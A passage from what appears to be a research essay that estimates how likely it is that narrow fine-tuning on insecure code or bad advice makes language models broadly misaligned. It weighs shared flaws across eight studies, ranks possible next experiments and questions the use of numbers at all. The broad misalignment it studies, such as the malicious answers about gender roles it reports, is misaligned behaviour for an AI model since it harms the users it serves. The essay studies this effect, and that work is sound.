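The human checks suggest that such a fault is unlikely. In the discussion below Hao and Andrews's post, a researcher who had experimented with variants of the insecure-code dataset said that the models' answers to a question about gender roles were clearly misaligned and unrelated to the training data. Someone who has read many such answers could reasonably put b well below 1%, which would bring the probability to about 0.96 if the other inputs stayed the same.

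The chance that the effect extends to advanced models is by far the most important input for those models. None of the eight studies was designed to measure that chance, and the evidence about model size and release date is mixed enough that estimates of 0.2 and 0.8 both seem defensible.

The calculation leaves out the null results, such as the open-weight models that training on insecure code did not affect. These results show that the tests can come out negative, which is a reason to keep a and b small. They also show that the effect is far from universal, so a claim that narrow bad training *always* causes broad misalignment would have a probability close to zero.

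### Choosing the next study

Suppose a laboratory can run only one more experiment. The table shows how a positive result would change the starting values of 0.89 for tested models and 0.45 for advanced ones under the main assumptions. The last two designs use questions fixed in advance and human graders who do not know how each model was trained. The calculation assumes that these precautions make the two designs independent of both shared faults.

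| Next study, if positive | Tested models | Advanced models |
|---|---|---|
| Same design as the original | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| New questions and a new automatic grader | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Human graders, models already tested | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Human graders, current advanced models | 0.96 | 0.78 |

Another positive repetition of the original design lowers both figures very slightly, because a sound study would occasionally miss a real effect while a faulty one would not. The decrease is too small to take seriously, but the lack of benefit does not depend on the exact numbers. Even if both faults were only a tenth as likely as assumed, the repetition would not increase the joint likelihood ratio.

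Testing current models adds the most overall. A negative result would reduce the probability of the claim about advanced models from 0.45 to about 0.09. Testing current models still adds the most if the chance that the effect extends to advanced models starts at 0.2 or 0.8 instead of 0.5.

The design could also address other doubts. Researchers could train each model on bad advice, correct advice, and harmless but unusual material, to separate the effect of harmful content from the effect Gupta and colleagues found with odd tastes. They could use models from several developers so that the result does not depend on one company's training methods. They could also include bad advice written by people to test whether the effect requires text from a language model. The main obstacle is that developers of closed models decide who may fine-tune them.

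### Whether to use numbers at all

There is a good case against calculations like this one. The 1% chance of a fault common to all eight studies is an assumption that nobody has measured, and a reader could mistake 0.89 for a finding. The list of possible faults is almost certainly incomplete. The person who chooses the inputs can adjust them, perhaps without noticing, until the answer seems right.

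Even defining a positive report takes judgement. The researcher who was convinced by the answers about gender roles thought quantitative claims were a real problem. It is unclear, for example, whether a model that often gives terrible, barely coherent answers is more misaligned than one that occasionally gives clever, malicious ones.

Gupta and colleagues offer an alternative that doesn't use probabilities. They sort claims into three levels, by whether they concern a model's behaviour, the practical consequences of that behaviour or the mechanism that causes it, and list the evidence each level requires. A claim about a mechanism, for instance, requires an experiment that changes the mechanism and observes the result. This helps prevent overstatement, and researchers can apply it without inventing any numbers. But the levels do not determine how much an eighth study adds to seven others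 of the same kind.

Anyone who draws a conclusion from the eight studies has to assume, at least implicitly, how many independent studies they are worth. Saying that eight papers have confirmed the effect treats them as roughly eight, while dismissing them as one result repeated eight times treats them as one. With the assumed prior and error rates, the probability of the effect in the tested models is more than 0.999 on the first view and about 0.53 on the second. Unstated weights still affect the conclusion, but they are harder for others to criticise.

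The numbers are most useful for showing which disagreements matter. Within the range above, different assumptions about the original eight questions lead to similar conclusions about the tested models. Conclusions about advanced models depend heavily on whether one assumes newer models are like older ones, and an experiment could help settle that. The probabilities of 0.89 and 0.45 deserve much less trust than these comparisons, and nobody should quote them without the assumptions behind them.
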